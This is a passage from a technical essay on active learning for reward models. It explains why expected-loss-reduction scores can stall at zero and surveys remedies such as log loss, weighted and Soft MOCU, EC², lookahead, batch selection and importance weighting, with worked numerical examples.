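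They also examined one run in which the method got stuck while learning a curved boundary. The highest score in the pool fell to zero after 22 labels, and the error stopped falling. Their modified score stayed positive, and the learner using it found the best classifier.

Their experiments on real data show when this matters. The task was to predict whether each of the 403 students in the User Knowledge dataset had knowledge in the upper or lower half of a four-level scale. The researchers used two of the input features to form a grid of 16 cells and learned the share of upper-half students in each cell separately. In eight randomly chosen cells, the prior was equivalent to having already seen ten upper-half and ten lower-half students. In the other eight, it wrongly favored the less common group, as if the learner had already seen five students from that group and two from the more common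 one.

Under this prior, the first label in a balanced cell breaks the tie and reduces the expected error from 0.5 to 10/21, or 0.476. The cell then scores zero, because one more label would either confirm the prediction or restore the tie. A misleading cell scores zero from the start, because one label can at most change the counts from five against two to five against three, and reversing the prediction would take four labels of the more common kind. After one label in each balanced cell, every candidate scores zero, but the predictions in the eight misleading cells are still wrong. Averaged over 150 runs, expected loss reduction clearly got stuck, while the modified score reached the best classifier with fewer labels than any other method.

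With two other priors, one uniform and one that leaned the right way, expected loss reduction instead did best of the five methods. By the same arithmetic, its scores also fall to zero in those experiments, after one label in each of the 16 cells for the uniform prior and in each of the eight balanced cells for the other. By then most of the predictions were presumably right, so there was little left to gain from choosing labels well. Zero scores are harmful when the learner is wrong and so confident that no single label can change its prediction.

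This could easily happen to a reward model. If it initially strongly favors longer answers, for example, one comparison where the rater picks the shorter answer may lower its confidence without changing any of its predictions.

### Why log loss works better

Mussmann and colleagues reached the same explanation while investigating why their 0–1 version did worse than their log-loss version. A label that changes no predictions can still make many of them more certain, and several such labels together may start to change predictions. Choosing outputs to label with a score that takes confidence into account can therefore lead to fewer errors in the long run than choosing them with a score that only counts errors.

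All of the comparisons used accuracy, the measure that the 0–1 version is designed to improve. Even so, the 0–1 version did clearly worse than the log-loss version in two settings, both without a shift between the initial and test images. On images of lymph-node tissue, accuracy averaged over the labelling process was 98.0% for log loss, 97.1% for 0–1 loss and 97.0% for random selection. On handwritten digits, the corresponding figures were 97.5%, 96.7% and 96.2%.

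The 0–1 version doesn't always fail. On wildlife photographs without a shift, it averaged 92.2%, compared with 92.5% for log loss and 88.0% for random selection. That task had 182 classes, so there may nearly always have been some predictions that one more label could change.

Log loss has no straight segments because entropy is curved everywhere. Labeling either comparison A or B reduces the expected log loss by about 0.006 bits per reference comparison, while labeling a necklace pair still scores zero. The learner would therefore label A or B rather than any of the 98 necklace pairs. In *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, Hu and Mussmann (2025) still use the log-loss score, although they choose each batch as if it were the last.

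Other losses work too. Tan, Du and Buntine (2023), in *Bayesian Estimate of Mean Proper Scores for Diversity-Enhanced Active Learning*, build acquisition scores from strictly proper scoring rules. These are ways of marking probabilistic forecasts that give the best expected mark only to the true probabilities. Log loss is one, and the Brier score, which uses squared error, is another. The Brier version scores a candidate by how much its label should change the predicted probabilities:

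$$S_i = \sum_j \mathbb{E}_{Y_i}\Big[\sum_y \big(P(Y_j=y \mid Y_i) - P(Y_j=y)\big)^2\Big].$$

This is positive whenever an answer would change any probability in the reference sample, even if it changes no prediction. Huang and colleagues' formula for a broad class of losses has the same property when all the weights are equal, because it requires the function $\phi$ to be strictly convex. Tan and colleagues report that their log and Brier versions consistently outperformed the other methods they tested on four text and two image datasets.

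A score that rewards every change in probability can't reach zero early, but it also rewards changes that will never matter. In the one-input example, a log-loss score rewards learning the exact probability near the ends, where the best prediction is already clear.

### Bending the 0–1 score

Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid zero scores while still ignoring uncertainty that can't affect a prediction. For reference comparison $j$, let $K_j$ be the expected error now minus the expected error if the learner knew the true reward function. Both comparisons in the example have $K_j = 0.45 - 0.35 = 0.10$. The average of $K_j$ over the reference sample is the *mean objective cost of uncertainty* (MOCU), and the 0–1 score is the expected fall in MOCU from one label.

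Their *weighted MOCU* replaces $K_j$ with

$$(1 - cK_j)\,K_j, \qquad 0 < c \le 1,$$

which curves where $K_j$ alone would be straight. When the ordinary score is zero, the new score works out as $c$ times the variance of $K_j$ across the possible answers, averaged over the reference sample. For comparison A, $K_j$ becomes 0.133 or 0.073, depending on the rater's answer. The weighted average is still 0.10, but the variance is 0.0009, and the same is true for B. With $c=1$, a label on A therefore scores 0.0009 instead of zero. If all plausible reward functions agree on the best prediction for a comparison, its $K_j$ is zero and stays zero, so the method still ignores irrelevant uncertainty. A smaller $c$ keeps the score closer to the original, which helps with the first few labels but can slow learning later.

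In a second paper from 2021, Zhao and colleagues bend the score in a different way. The expected error on a comparison is 1 minus the highest predicted probability. *Soft MOCU* replaces that maximum with a smooth approximation,

$$\max_y P(y) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\log \sum_y e^{kP(y)}.$$

The approximation gets closer as $k$ increases. A label on A scores 0.008 with $k=10$ and 0.002 with $k=100$. In the one-input example, a learner with $k=1$ behaved much like one that maximised information gain. With $k=10$ or $k=100$, it did well early and beat both information gain and the original score in the long run. With $k=10{,}000$, the curve was so nearly straight that learning slowed again.

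Another test of Soft MOCU used all four levels of the User Knowledge data, with a strongly misleading prior in half of the cells. For about the first 20 labels, all the methods were learning the cells with a uniform prior. Information gain then kept selecting those cells because they were still the most uncertain, although further labels there didn't improve the predictions. At this stage, learning was slow with the original MOCU score and fastest with Soft MOCU at $k=100$.

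### What the convergence theorems require

Both papers prove that MOCU falls to zero with probability 1 as the number of labels grows, so the learner ends up with the best possible predictions. The proofs follow the same steps. There are finitely many candidates, so raters must label some of them infinitely often. The learner eventually gains nothing new from repeated labels on the same candidate, so that candidate's score shrinks towards zero. The learner always picks the candidate with the highest score, so all the other scores must shrink towards zero too. With the modified scores, this can only happen if no avoidable error remains, but with the original 0–1 score, it can happen while avoidable error remains.

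The theorems assume finitely many comparisons and reward functions, and a prior that gives the true reward function a positive probability. A developer who represents the posterior with 100 sampled reward functions meets the first condition but almost certainly not the second. If raters have different tastes, there may be no single true reward function, and then the theorems give no guarantee.

Raters must also be able to label the same pair repeatedly. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, and even the pseudo-code in Zhao and colleagues' first paper removes each candidate from the pool after labelling it. A developer could ask more raters about the same pair, but each extra label costs as much as a label on a new pair.

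The candidate pool also has to include the reference comparisons. The proof for weighted MOCU works by finding a reference comparison with avoidable error and showing that labelling it has a positive score. A developer who selects from old response pairs but cares about next month's prompts has no such guarantee, even with log loss, because some labels are useful only in combination with others.

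The theorem for weighted MOCU applies only when there are two possible answers, so it covers choosing between two responses but not picking the best of three. Zhao and colleagues give a three-answer example in which the score stays at zero. One model has a prior probability of 0.8 and gives the answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Two other models have prior probabilities of 0.1 each. One gives the answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the other gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. After any label, the first answer is still the most likely, with a probability of 0.4, and $K$ is still 0.02, so the score is zero. The proof for Soft MOCU allows any finite number of answers.

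Tan and colleagues prove a similar result for strictly proper scoring rules and information gain. Their proof also assumes that different parameter settings give different predictions. Most neural networks don't meet this condition, because many different sets of weights compute the same function.

None of these theorems shows how fast the error falls. Random selection with repeated labels also converges under Zhao and colleagues' conditions, because it labels every candidate infinitely often. The theorems show that learning does not stall permanently, but only the experiments give evidence that the modified scores reduce the number of labels needed.

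### Policy regret has the same flaw

Scoring labels by the expected gain in the policy's reward, instead of by 0–1 loss, doesn't solve the problem if the policy always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. The value of the best response is the maximum of several expected rewards, each linear in the posterior, so it is also piecewise linear. A label therefore scores zero unless some possible answer from the labeler would change which response the policy gives.

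In an invented example with two responses, the first has a reward 0.5 higher than the second with probability 75%, and 0.5 lower with probability 25%. The policy gives the first response, with an expected regret of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers the better response only 62% of the time. If the rater prefers the second response, the probability that the first is better drops from 75% to 65%. The policy therefore still gives the first response whichever one the rater prefers, so the label's one-step score is zero. The policy would change only after three raters in a row preferred the second response. As *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) explains, it can take several observations to justify a change of action.

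A KL penalty removes the straight pieces. The penalised policy doesn't switch abruptly from one response to another, but gives each a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated reward. Let $\bar r(x,y)$ be the posterior mean reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\tau$ the weight of the penalty. The best achievable value of the penalised objective for prompt $x$ is

$$V_\tau(\bar r) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{\bar r(x,y)/\tau}\big],$$

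a standard formula that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives for language models. This is convex in the mean reward. A label may raise or lower the mean reward of a response, but the changes average out to zero over the possible answers. By the argument for concave losses turned upside down, the expected value can't fall. It rises whenever an answer would change the estimated gap between two responses that the reference policy can produce.

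The gain can still be tiny. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\tau$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference policy can produce. The flaw therefore gradually returns. In another invented example, the reference policy gives two responses with equal probability, and one has a mean reward 1 higher than the other. A label will change this gap to 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. Without a penalty, the same response is better in either case, so the label is worth nothing. The table shows the expected gain in the penalised objective for different values of $\tau$.

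| Weight of the KL penalty, $\tau$ | Expected gain from the label |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0147 |
| 1 | 0.0245 |
| 0.5 | 0.0270 |
| 0.2 | 0.0066 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| No penalty | 0 |

For $\tau = 1$, the value before the label is $V = \log\big((1+e^{1})/2\big) = 0.6201$. After the label, it is either $\log\big((1+e^{1.5})/2\big) = 1.0083$ or $\log\big((1+e^{0.5})/2\big) = 0.2809$. The average of these is 0.6446, which is 0.0245 higher than before the label.

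For small changes in the gap, the gain is roughly

$$\frac{v}{2\tau}\,p(1-p),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the change in the gap and $p$ is the probability that the policy gives the better response. At $\tau = 0.1$, the policy gives the worse response only about once in 22,000 times, so a modest change in its estimated reward makes almost no difference. A positive score as small as 0.0003 would still rank the candidates correctly if the posterior were exact. With a limited number of sampled reward functions, approximation errors could easily be larger than the differences between scores.

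A label can also improve the penalised objective while lowering reward. At $\tau = 0.1$, the label in this example is expected to lower the policy's average reward by about 0.0016. If the gap shrinks to 0.5, the policy stays closer to the reference policy to reduce the penalty, so it gives the worse response more often. The smaller penalty outweighs the lost reward in the objective, but users experience only the lost reward.

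A developer could use a larger $\tau$ to score labels than to train the policy. This is very similar to Soft MOCU. With a uniform reference policy, $V_\tau$ is the same log-sum-exp function plus a constant, with $\tau$ in place of $1/k$ and rewards in place of probabilities. Like $k$, the scoring $\tau$ would need tuning, because the scores almost vanish if it is too small, and if it is too large, labels can score highly for changing the estimated rewards of responses that the trained policy will hardly ever give.

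## When several labels are worth more together than apart

Log loss solves the problem in the detail-and-brevity example because a single label shifts the learner's predictions slightly. But a smoother loss doesn't help with some labels, which change no prediction on their own and resolve the learner's uncertainty only in combination.

### Two questions that only work as a pair

Suppose a tax assistant's response calculates a bill using the rates for one of two tax years. Users want the bill for one of those years, and the response is good only if the years match. The learner is given neither year, so it treats the two as independent and assigns each possible year a probability of 50%. One label can give either the year whose rates the response uses or the year users want, and both kinds of label are always correct. The learner can also request a rater's judgment of whether the response is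 good, but the rater is right only 55% of the time.

| Labels bought | Expected error | Remaining entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 |
| Year used | 50% | 1 |
| Year wanted | 50% | 1 |
| One rating | 45% | 0.993 |
| One rating and either year | 45% | 0.993 |
| Two ratings from different raters | 45% | 0.986 |
| Both years | **0%** | **0** |

If the learner finds out that the response uses last year's rates, there is still a 50% chance that users want last year's bill. The probability that the response is good stays at 0.5, so any score that depends only on this probability is zero, including scores based on log loss, the Brier score or weighted MOCU. A rating moves the probability to 0.55 or 0.45, so only the rating has a positive score. With only two labels allowed, one-step selection therefore requests a rating first and can no longer reach zero error.

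A larger budget doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The answer to a single year question leaves the learner's probability unchanged, however many ratings it has. A learner that uses log loss will keep choosing ratings indefinitely if it can keep finding new raters who make independent mistakes, and it needs about 270 ratings to get the error down to 5%.

The convergence theorem for weighted MOCU doesn't cover this case, because Zhao and colleagues assume that raters can label every prediction that matters. Here the one that matters is whether the response is good, which nobody can label reliably. If only one rating is available, every remaining score is zero after the learner collects that rating, even though the error is still 45% and two more labels together would eliminate it.

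Choosing questions by information gain about the hidden facts works much better. Each year question yields a full bit about them, while the rating yields only 0.007 bits, so the learner asks about both years and makes no error. Under the earlier division into relevant and irrelevant information, the first answer's bit is entirely irrelevant to whether the response is good until the second answer arrives.

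### Diminishing returns

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give a condition under which greedy selection is provably close to the best possible plan. Let $f$ be the benefit from the labels bought so far, such as the reduction in expected error. Let $\psi$ be the answers received, and let $\Delta(e \mid \psi)$ be the expected increase in $f$ from buying label $e$ next. The benefit is *adaptive monotone* if this increase is never negative. It is *adaptive submodular* if

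$$\Delta(e \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(e \mid \psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains all the answers in $\psi$ and possibly more. In other words, a label never becomes more valuable because other answers arrived first.

If both conditions hold, greedy selection with $\ell$ labels achieves at least a fraction $1 - e^{-\ell/k}$ of the expected benefit of the best plan with $k$ labels. This fraction is $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, with equal budgets, and 86% when greedy selection has twice the budget. A weaker guarantee holds when the scores are only approximate. If every label chosen has at least half the expected benefit of the best one available, greedy selection still achieves at least 39% with equal budgets.

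The tax-year example violates the second condition. Asking which year users want does not reduce the expected error at the start, but reduces it by 0.5 once the learner knows which year the response uses. With two labels, one-step selection reduces the expected error by 0.05, which is 10% of the best plan's reduction. If the rater were right 51% of the time, this share would be 2%.

Diminishing returns also save computation. A candidate's score can't have risen since the program last calculated it, so the program can skip recalculating any score that was already below the current best. In two sensor-selection problems, this made greedy selection roughly 4 to 40 times faster. The shortcut is unsafe in the tax-year example, where the program could keep an old score of zero for a question that has since become decisive.

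Golovin and Krause prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best plan's benefit on all problems that lack adaptive submodularity.

### Scoring pairs of explanations

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show how badly one-step scores can perform when tests are informative only in combination. In one version of their construction, a learner must identify one of 1,024 classes. Ten tests each reveal a binary digit of the class number, but a hidden switch determines whether 0s and 1s are swapped in the results. An eleventh test reveals the switch. Together these 11 tests always identify the class, but none of them changes any class probability on its own. Other tests check one class at a time. A greedy rule based only on the class probabilities needs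 more than 500 tests on average, whatever loss it uses.

Their solution is to score something other than the loss. *Equivalence class edge cutting* (EC²) starts with every possible combination of hidden facts and groups together those that lead to the same decision. It then works as follows:

1. Draw an edge between every two combinations that lead to different decisions.
2. Give each edge a weight equal to the product of the two combinations' probabilities.
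3. Remove an edge when an answer rules out the combination at either end.
4. Request the label that should remove the most weight.

In the tax-year example, two of the four combinations of years make the response good and two make it bad. This gives four edges, each with weight 1/16. Answering one year question removes three edges, for a score of 0.1875, and answering the other removes the last. The first answer scores above zero because it rules out combinations, even though the response is still equally likely to be good or bad.

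EC² is adaptive submodular, which gives it a guarantee on the number of labels needed to be sure of the right decision, but not on accuracy after two labels. If we treat the rater's possible mistake as another hidden fact, the rating scores 0.1881, slightly more than either year question, so EC² would also choose the rating first. If only one rating is available, it would then select both year questions, and the right decision would be certain after three labels.

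The guarantee is also loose. The 2010 paper on EC² puts the expected number of labels within a logarithmic factor of the optimum, while a revised version of *Adaptive Submodularity* gives a squared logarithmic factor. Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, calculates that the bound allows about 28 tests on a small problem with a budget of three. When raters are noisy, even running every available test may not give certainty. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) extends the approach to that case.

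Golovin and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles preference learning. A simulated person chose between pairs of lotteries, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model's logistic formula. The program had to identify which of four economic theories described the person's choices. Over 1,000 simulations, one-step value of information did significantly worse than random selection. A fast approximation to EC² did best, followed by information gain. The value-of-information rule apparently used 0–1 loss, so scores stuck at zero may explain part of its failure. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain slightly outperformed the approximation, and both beat random selection.

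### Planning several labels ahead

The direct remedy is lookahead. Let $V_0(\psi)$ be the expected loss if the learner stops with the answers $\psi$. The lowest expected loss with $d$ more labels is then

$$V_d(\psi) = \min_i \; \mathbb{E}_{Y_i}\big[V_{d-1}(\psi, Y_i)\big].$$

Ordinary expected loss reduction uses $d=1$. With $d=2$, the learner calculates that querying one year and then the other leads to zero error. But two steps aren't always enough. If whether a response is good depends on whether an odd number of three independent fair coins came up heads, any two answers reveal nothing about whether it is good, and the learner has to plan three steps ahead. Sengupta proves more generally that if no set of fewer than $k$ answers changes the prediction, looking fewer than $k$ steps ahead has no benefit.

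The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. With $n$ candidates and two possible answers to each, looking $k$ steps ahead means evaluating about $(2n)^k$ sequences of questions and answers. For 10,000 candidates, this is 20,000 sequences at one step, 400 million at two and 8 trillion at three. A computer that evaluates a million sequences per second would take under seven minutes to choose a label with two-step lookahead and about three months with three-step. To plan a whole budget of 50,000 labels, it would have to evaluate a number of sequences about 215,000 digits long.

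In *Budgeted Learning of Naïve-Bayes Classifiers*, Lizotte, Madani and Greiner (2003) tested a form of lookahead that takes less computation. In their problem, the learner knows the class of every training example but has to pay for each feature value. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. For each pair of feature and class, their method calculates the expected loss if the learner spent its whole remaining budget on that feature for examples of that class. It then buys one feature value for the pair with the lowest expected loss and recalculates.

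They compared this with greedy loss reduction on a dataset of poisonous and edible mushrooms with 22 features. The lookahead method had the lowest error with a budget of 100 purchases, averaged over 50 trials. Both methods used a smooth loss, so the straight segments of 0–1 loss did not cause the greedy method's disadvantage. In simulated data where only one of ten features was informative, lookahead needed about half as many purchases as buying features in rotation. When all ten were informative, no method had an advantage.

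The best lookahead depth depended on the budget. On the mushroom data with a budget of 300, looking 30 purchases ahead did better early on, and looking 80 ahead did better later. A learner that planned for 300 purchases did worse after 50 purchases than one that had planned for 50. This form of lookahead wouldn't solve the tax-year example, though, because it considers only repeated purchases of the same feature, and asking about the same year twice reveals nothing new.

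Recent evidence comes mostly from *feature acquisition*, where a program chooses which measurements to take of a new case before predicting its class. In *Learning-To-Measure*, Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chest X-ray that is informative only after an electrocardiogram. On 200 synthetic tasks, a version of their method that looked one step further ahead beat the greedy version, even on tasks where greedy selection should have been enough. These results are only indirect evidence about reward models, because each measurement improves a single prediction, while a preference label changes a reward model that makes many.

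*BRiG-AFA* (Feng, Li and Li, 2026) trains a separate network for each remaining budget to predict the final loss after taking a given measurement, and compares this with using the one-step network throughout. On a synthetic task, where one feature shows which of the others matter, planning ahead raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with two measurements but only 0.8 with eight. The table shows the change in accuracy on two real datasets, one of clothing images and one from particle physics.

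| Measurements | Fashion-MNIST | MiniBooNE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4.1 | −0.8 |
| 4 | **+10.2** | −1.0 |
| 8 | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| 16 | +0.2 | +0.9 |

Planning helped most on the clothing images when the program could measure 4 of the 20 available pixels. When it could measure 16, both methods measured nearly all of them. Feng and colleagues suggest that errors may have accumulated on the physics data, because each network learns from the predictions of the network for the next smaller budget.

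Sengupta also found that looking further ahead rarely helped on real data. Across nine datasets, looking three steps ahead instead of two raised the average score by 0.01, on a scale where a correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. The confidence interval included zero. The gains were clear on problems designed to require looking further ahead, but even there, combining a one-step score with a limited form of lookahead could often replace most of the search. The one-step score was the information gain about the hidden cause of the answers. On one set of designed problems, this combination came within 0.003 of full three-step search with about a twelfth of the work.

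But that score depends on how the developer describes the hidden cause. Sengupta proves this with two fair coins that jointly determine the label, as in the tax-year example, and an irrelevant question with four possible answers. With a budget of two questions, the method asks about both coins if the description includes only the coins. If the description also includes the irrelevant answer, that question provides two bits of information while each coin provides one, so the method favours it and can no longer learn both coins. Exact two-step lookahead finds the right questions under either description.

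### Choosing a batch

Developers rarely buy labels one at a time. Under a contract for 50,000 comparisons in six weekly deliveries, a developer sends raters more than 8,000 pairs before seeing any answers. The simplest approach is to send the pairs with the highest one-step scores. These are often near-duplicates, because when one pair is informative, similar pairs usually are too.

Suppose a developer can send two of three pairs to raters. Pairs A and A′ are differently worded versions of the same question about home offices, and pair B is about pensions. For each topic, one of two kinds of advice is better, and the learner assigns each kind a 50% chance of being the better one. Raters identify the better kind 90% of the time. Home offices account for 60% of the reference sample and pensions for 40%, and knowing which kind of advice is better on a topic is enough to predict every reference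 comparison on that topic. Labeling A or A′ alone reduces expected log loss by 0.319 bits per reference comparison, and labeling B alone reduces it by 0.212.

| Batch | Sum of separate scores | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | **0.637** | 0.445 |
| A and B | 0.531 | **0.531** |

Ranking the pairs separately selects A and A′. But once A is in the batch, A′ adds only 0.127, mainly as a check on the first rater, while B adds its full 0.212.

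A *joint score* measures the expected loss after all the answers in a batch arrive. A batch of 100 pairs has about $10^{30}$ possible combinations of answers, so the score generally can't be computed exactly. A common shortcut is to build the batch one pair at a time, adding whichever pair improves the joint score most. For information gain about the reward function, this shortcut has the 63% guarantee if raters' answers are independent once the reward function is known, because labels then have diminishing returns. For expected loss reduction, the shortcut can fail in the same way as one-step selection. It would add a rating before either tax-year question, whereas scoring every batch of two would find the pair of year questions. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) instead builds batches for neural networks from the EC² criterion.

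Adding a *diversity term*, which rewards candidates for being unlike those already in the batch, takes less computation. Tan and colleagues combine their scores with a diversity method, and the prompt-entropy term in BAL-PM has a similar effect. The weight of the term is hard to choose. Once A is in the batch, the developer has to subtract a penalty of at least 0.107 from the score of A′ before B ranks higher. If the penalty exceeds 0.319, even a worthless pair about Latin verse ranks above A′, although A′ would still have added 0.127.

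Even a well-chosen batch can need many more labels than asking one question at a time, because no answer can influence the other questions in the batch. Golovin and Krause illustrate this with a search for a threshold. Suppose raters prefer longer responses up to some length and shorter ones beyond it, and there are 1,024 possible turning points. If raters never make mistakes, a learner that sees each answer before asking the next question can find the turning point with 10 labels by halving the range each time. A single batch needs 1,023 labels to be sure of finding it. With two batches, 31 labels in each are enough.

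## Why selected labels are not a random sample

Ten labels are enough to locate a turning point among 1,024 candidates only if there is exactly one. If raters' preferences don't fit that pattern, a learner that selects only lengths near the supposed turning point may never collect the labels that would show this. The optimality argument assumes that the learner's probabilities are sound, which excludes this case. Even with a fixed policy, that assumption can fail for separate reasons: the labelled pairs may be unlike the pairs the model will encounter, the learner estimates its own future loss, and raters disagree with one another and change their minds.

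### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example in which selection leads to the wrong answer no matter how many labels the learner collects. Points lie in four groups on a line, and the learner looks for a threshold that separates negative points from positive ones. The points could be responses sorted by length, each compared with the same standard reply. The learner would then assume that raters prefer every response above a certain length to the standard reply, and none below it.

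| Responses | Share | What raters prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 45% | The standard reply |
| Short | 5% | The response |
| Medium | 5% | The standard reply for the shorter half, the response for the longer half |
| Long | 45% | The response |

The short group could consist of direct answers to yes-or-no questions. If the learner starts with five random labels, there is a 59% chance that they all come from the two large groups. The threshold then seems to lie about halfway between those groups, among the medium responses. A learner that always queries the response nearest its threshold will query medium responses forever. Its threshold settles in the middle of that group, and it misclassifies every short response, an error of 5%. A threshold just below the short group would misclassify only the shorter half of the medium group, an error of 2.5%.

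A Bayesian learner with the right model doesn't have this problem. Let $q_m$ be the probability of choosing pair $x_m$, given the earlier labels. The posterior over reward functions $\theta$ is

$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_m q_m\, p(y_m \mid x_m, \theta).$$

The learner chooses pairs without knowing the true $\theta$, so $q_m$ is the same for every $\theta$ and cancels. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) report in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that David MacKay dismissed selection bias on such grounds in 1992. They point out that his argument assumes a *well-specified* model, one whose possible reward functions include the true one.

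No threshold fits all four groups, so the threshold learner has a misspecified model. Using a posterior over thresholds doesn't solve this if the learner also assumes that raters never make mistakes, because one medium response that loses to the standard reply would then rule out every lower threshold, including the best one.

Now suppose the model treats the short group separately, with a 50% chance that raters prefer all of those responses. Suppose also that the turning point is equally likely to be anywhere in the medium group. One label on a short response would cut the expected error by 2.5 percentage points, while the best label in the medium group would cut it by 0.6. Expected loss reduction would therefore select a short response for labeling first.

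Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes an algorithm that doesn't need a perfect model. It keeps every threshold whose error so far is close to the lowest, and requests a label whenever those thresholds disagree about a response. Thresholds on both sides of the short group remain after the first few labels, so the algorithm requests labels for short responses too. When all the remaining thresholds agree, it fills in the label itself, which keeps the training data in the same proportions as the population. A filled-in label may be wrong, but it adds the same error to every remaining threshold, so their ranking by error doesn't change.

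The drawback is that this algorithm requests labels that are only slightly informative. When Dasgupta wrote the survey, every method known to work without a perfect classifier was similarly cautious. Disagreement among raters limits the savings further. If even the best reward model mispredicts 30% of choices, and the developer wants an error rate very close to that, no method can guarantee using much less than 30% of the labels that random selection needs, ignoring constant factors.

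Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy is to sort the pool into clusters of similar items and choose at random within each cluster. Their method splits clusters whose labels are mixed and samples less often from clusters whose labels nearly all agree. It can still waste labels and do worse than random selection. Suppose half the pool has 5% minority labels that further splitting could isolate, while the other half stays evenly mixed however finely it is split, like the necklace recommendations. The method would sample the evenly mixed half ten times as often.

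### Weighting the labels

Importance weighting corrects the proportions afterwards. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, use it to train classifiers on selected labels. Langford, in *Active Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the steps for a stream of examples:

1. Take the next unlabelled example and choose a probability $p$ of requesting its label.
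2. Request the label with that probability.
3. If the label arrives, add the example to the training set with weight $1/p$.
4. Retrain on the weighted examples.

An example with one chance in ten of getting a label counts ten times if it gets one, so on average every example counts once. Suppose raters label every medium response in the four-group example and a random tenth of the others. For every 1,000 responses, the expected numbers of errors are:

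| | Threshold in the medium group | Threshold below the short group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among labelled responses | **5** | 25 |
| Errors after weighting | 50 | **25** |

Given enough data, weighting makes the learner pick the better threshold instead of the worse one, and Langford states in his slides that this works for any rule that keeps $p$ above zero. But the figure of 50 comes from about five labelled short responses, each counted ten times. That is an error rate of 5% with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if raters labelled everything.

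Langford's rule for choosing $p$ compares the best classifier so far with the best one that would label the new example differently. If their weighted error rates are close, $p$ is 1. Otherwise $p$ falls with the square of their difference.

Reward-model developers usually select from a fixed pool, and each pair leaves the pool after a rater labels it. Weights of $1/p$ are then no longer right on average. Farquhar and colleagues derive weights that are. For the $m$-th of $M$ labels from a pool of $N$ pairs, the weight is

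$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

Under uniform selection, every weight is 1. For the first of 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000 pairs, the weight is 0.19 if the program was ten times as likely to choose that pair as under uniform selection, and 9.1 if it was a tenth as likely.

These weights remove the bias only if every remaining pair has some chance of selection. A program that always picks the highest-scoring pair gives the others no chance. The developer can instead convert the scores into selection probabilities, or let the program choose at random some of the time.

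An unbiased loss doesn't always produce a better model. The weights improved linear regression but slightly worsened a neural network with about 80,000 parameters trained to classify handwritten digits. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. Selected examples are harder than average, so the unweighted training loss overestimates the loss on the population. Overfitting pushes the training loss below the population loss, because the network fits its training examples better than new ones. In the digit experiments the two errors were of similar size, so correcting only the selection error made the network worse.

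Fitting a straight line also means compromising between unusual and ordinary examples, whereas a flexible network can often fit both. By this reasoning, weights are more likely to help a reward model with only a linear layer trained on frozen embeddings than one with billions of trained parameters. Overfitting is not an issue when the selected labels are used to evaluate a finished model, and Farquhar and colleagues expect the weights to be useful in most of these cases.

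### When no version of the model is right

Weighting makes the data more representative. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, show that representative data aren't the only thing that matters when the model is misspecified. Let $f^\star$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best approximation that the model can express and $\hat f$ the one that training produces. The average squared error on test cases is

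$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f^\star)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^\star)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^\star)(\hat f - \bar f)\big].$$

The choice of labels cannot change the first term. The last term depends on whether the error from limited data adds to the model's built-in error or offsets it. If the true reward gap is 3 and the best approximation is 2, an estimate of 1 has a squared error of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. An estimate of 3 is just as far from the best approximation, but its squared error is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

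Tang and colleagues multiply information gain by two factors, one that favours representative inputs and one that favours inputs where the errors should offset each other. They tested this score in simulations of locating sound sources and timing blood samples after a drug dose. In both, it had the lowest error of four methods, including random selection, although it selected the least representative inputs. They haven't tested it on preferences, where the built-in error is harder to estimate.

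### A criterion that grades itself

A misspecified model affects selection as well as training, because the learner uses the same model for both. Since Roy and McCallum's original work, expected loss reduction has estimated future loss from the learner's own probabilities. In the four-group example, Dasgupta and Hsu describe the learner as "mistakenly confident" about the overlooked group. Its probabilities imply no errors there, so a score based on them gives no reason to request labels from that group.

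Log loss prevents scores from getting stuck at zero when the learner's probabilities are sound, but it doesn't help much here. Suppose that on each topic, raters prefer the longer response with probability either 0.9 or 0.1. For pensions, the learner assigns 70% probability to 0.9, which is the true value. For yes-or-no questions, misleading early labels have led it to assign 99.9% probability to 0.9, but the true value is 0.1. The table gives log loss in bits per comparison.

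| | Pensions | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that the learner expects | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Actual expected loss | 0.70 | **2.99** |
| Loss if the learner knew the true probability | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Score for one label on the topic | **0.26** | 0.00004 |

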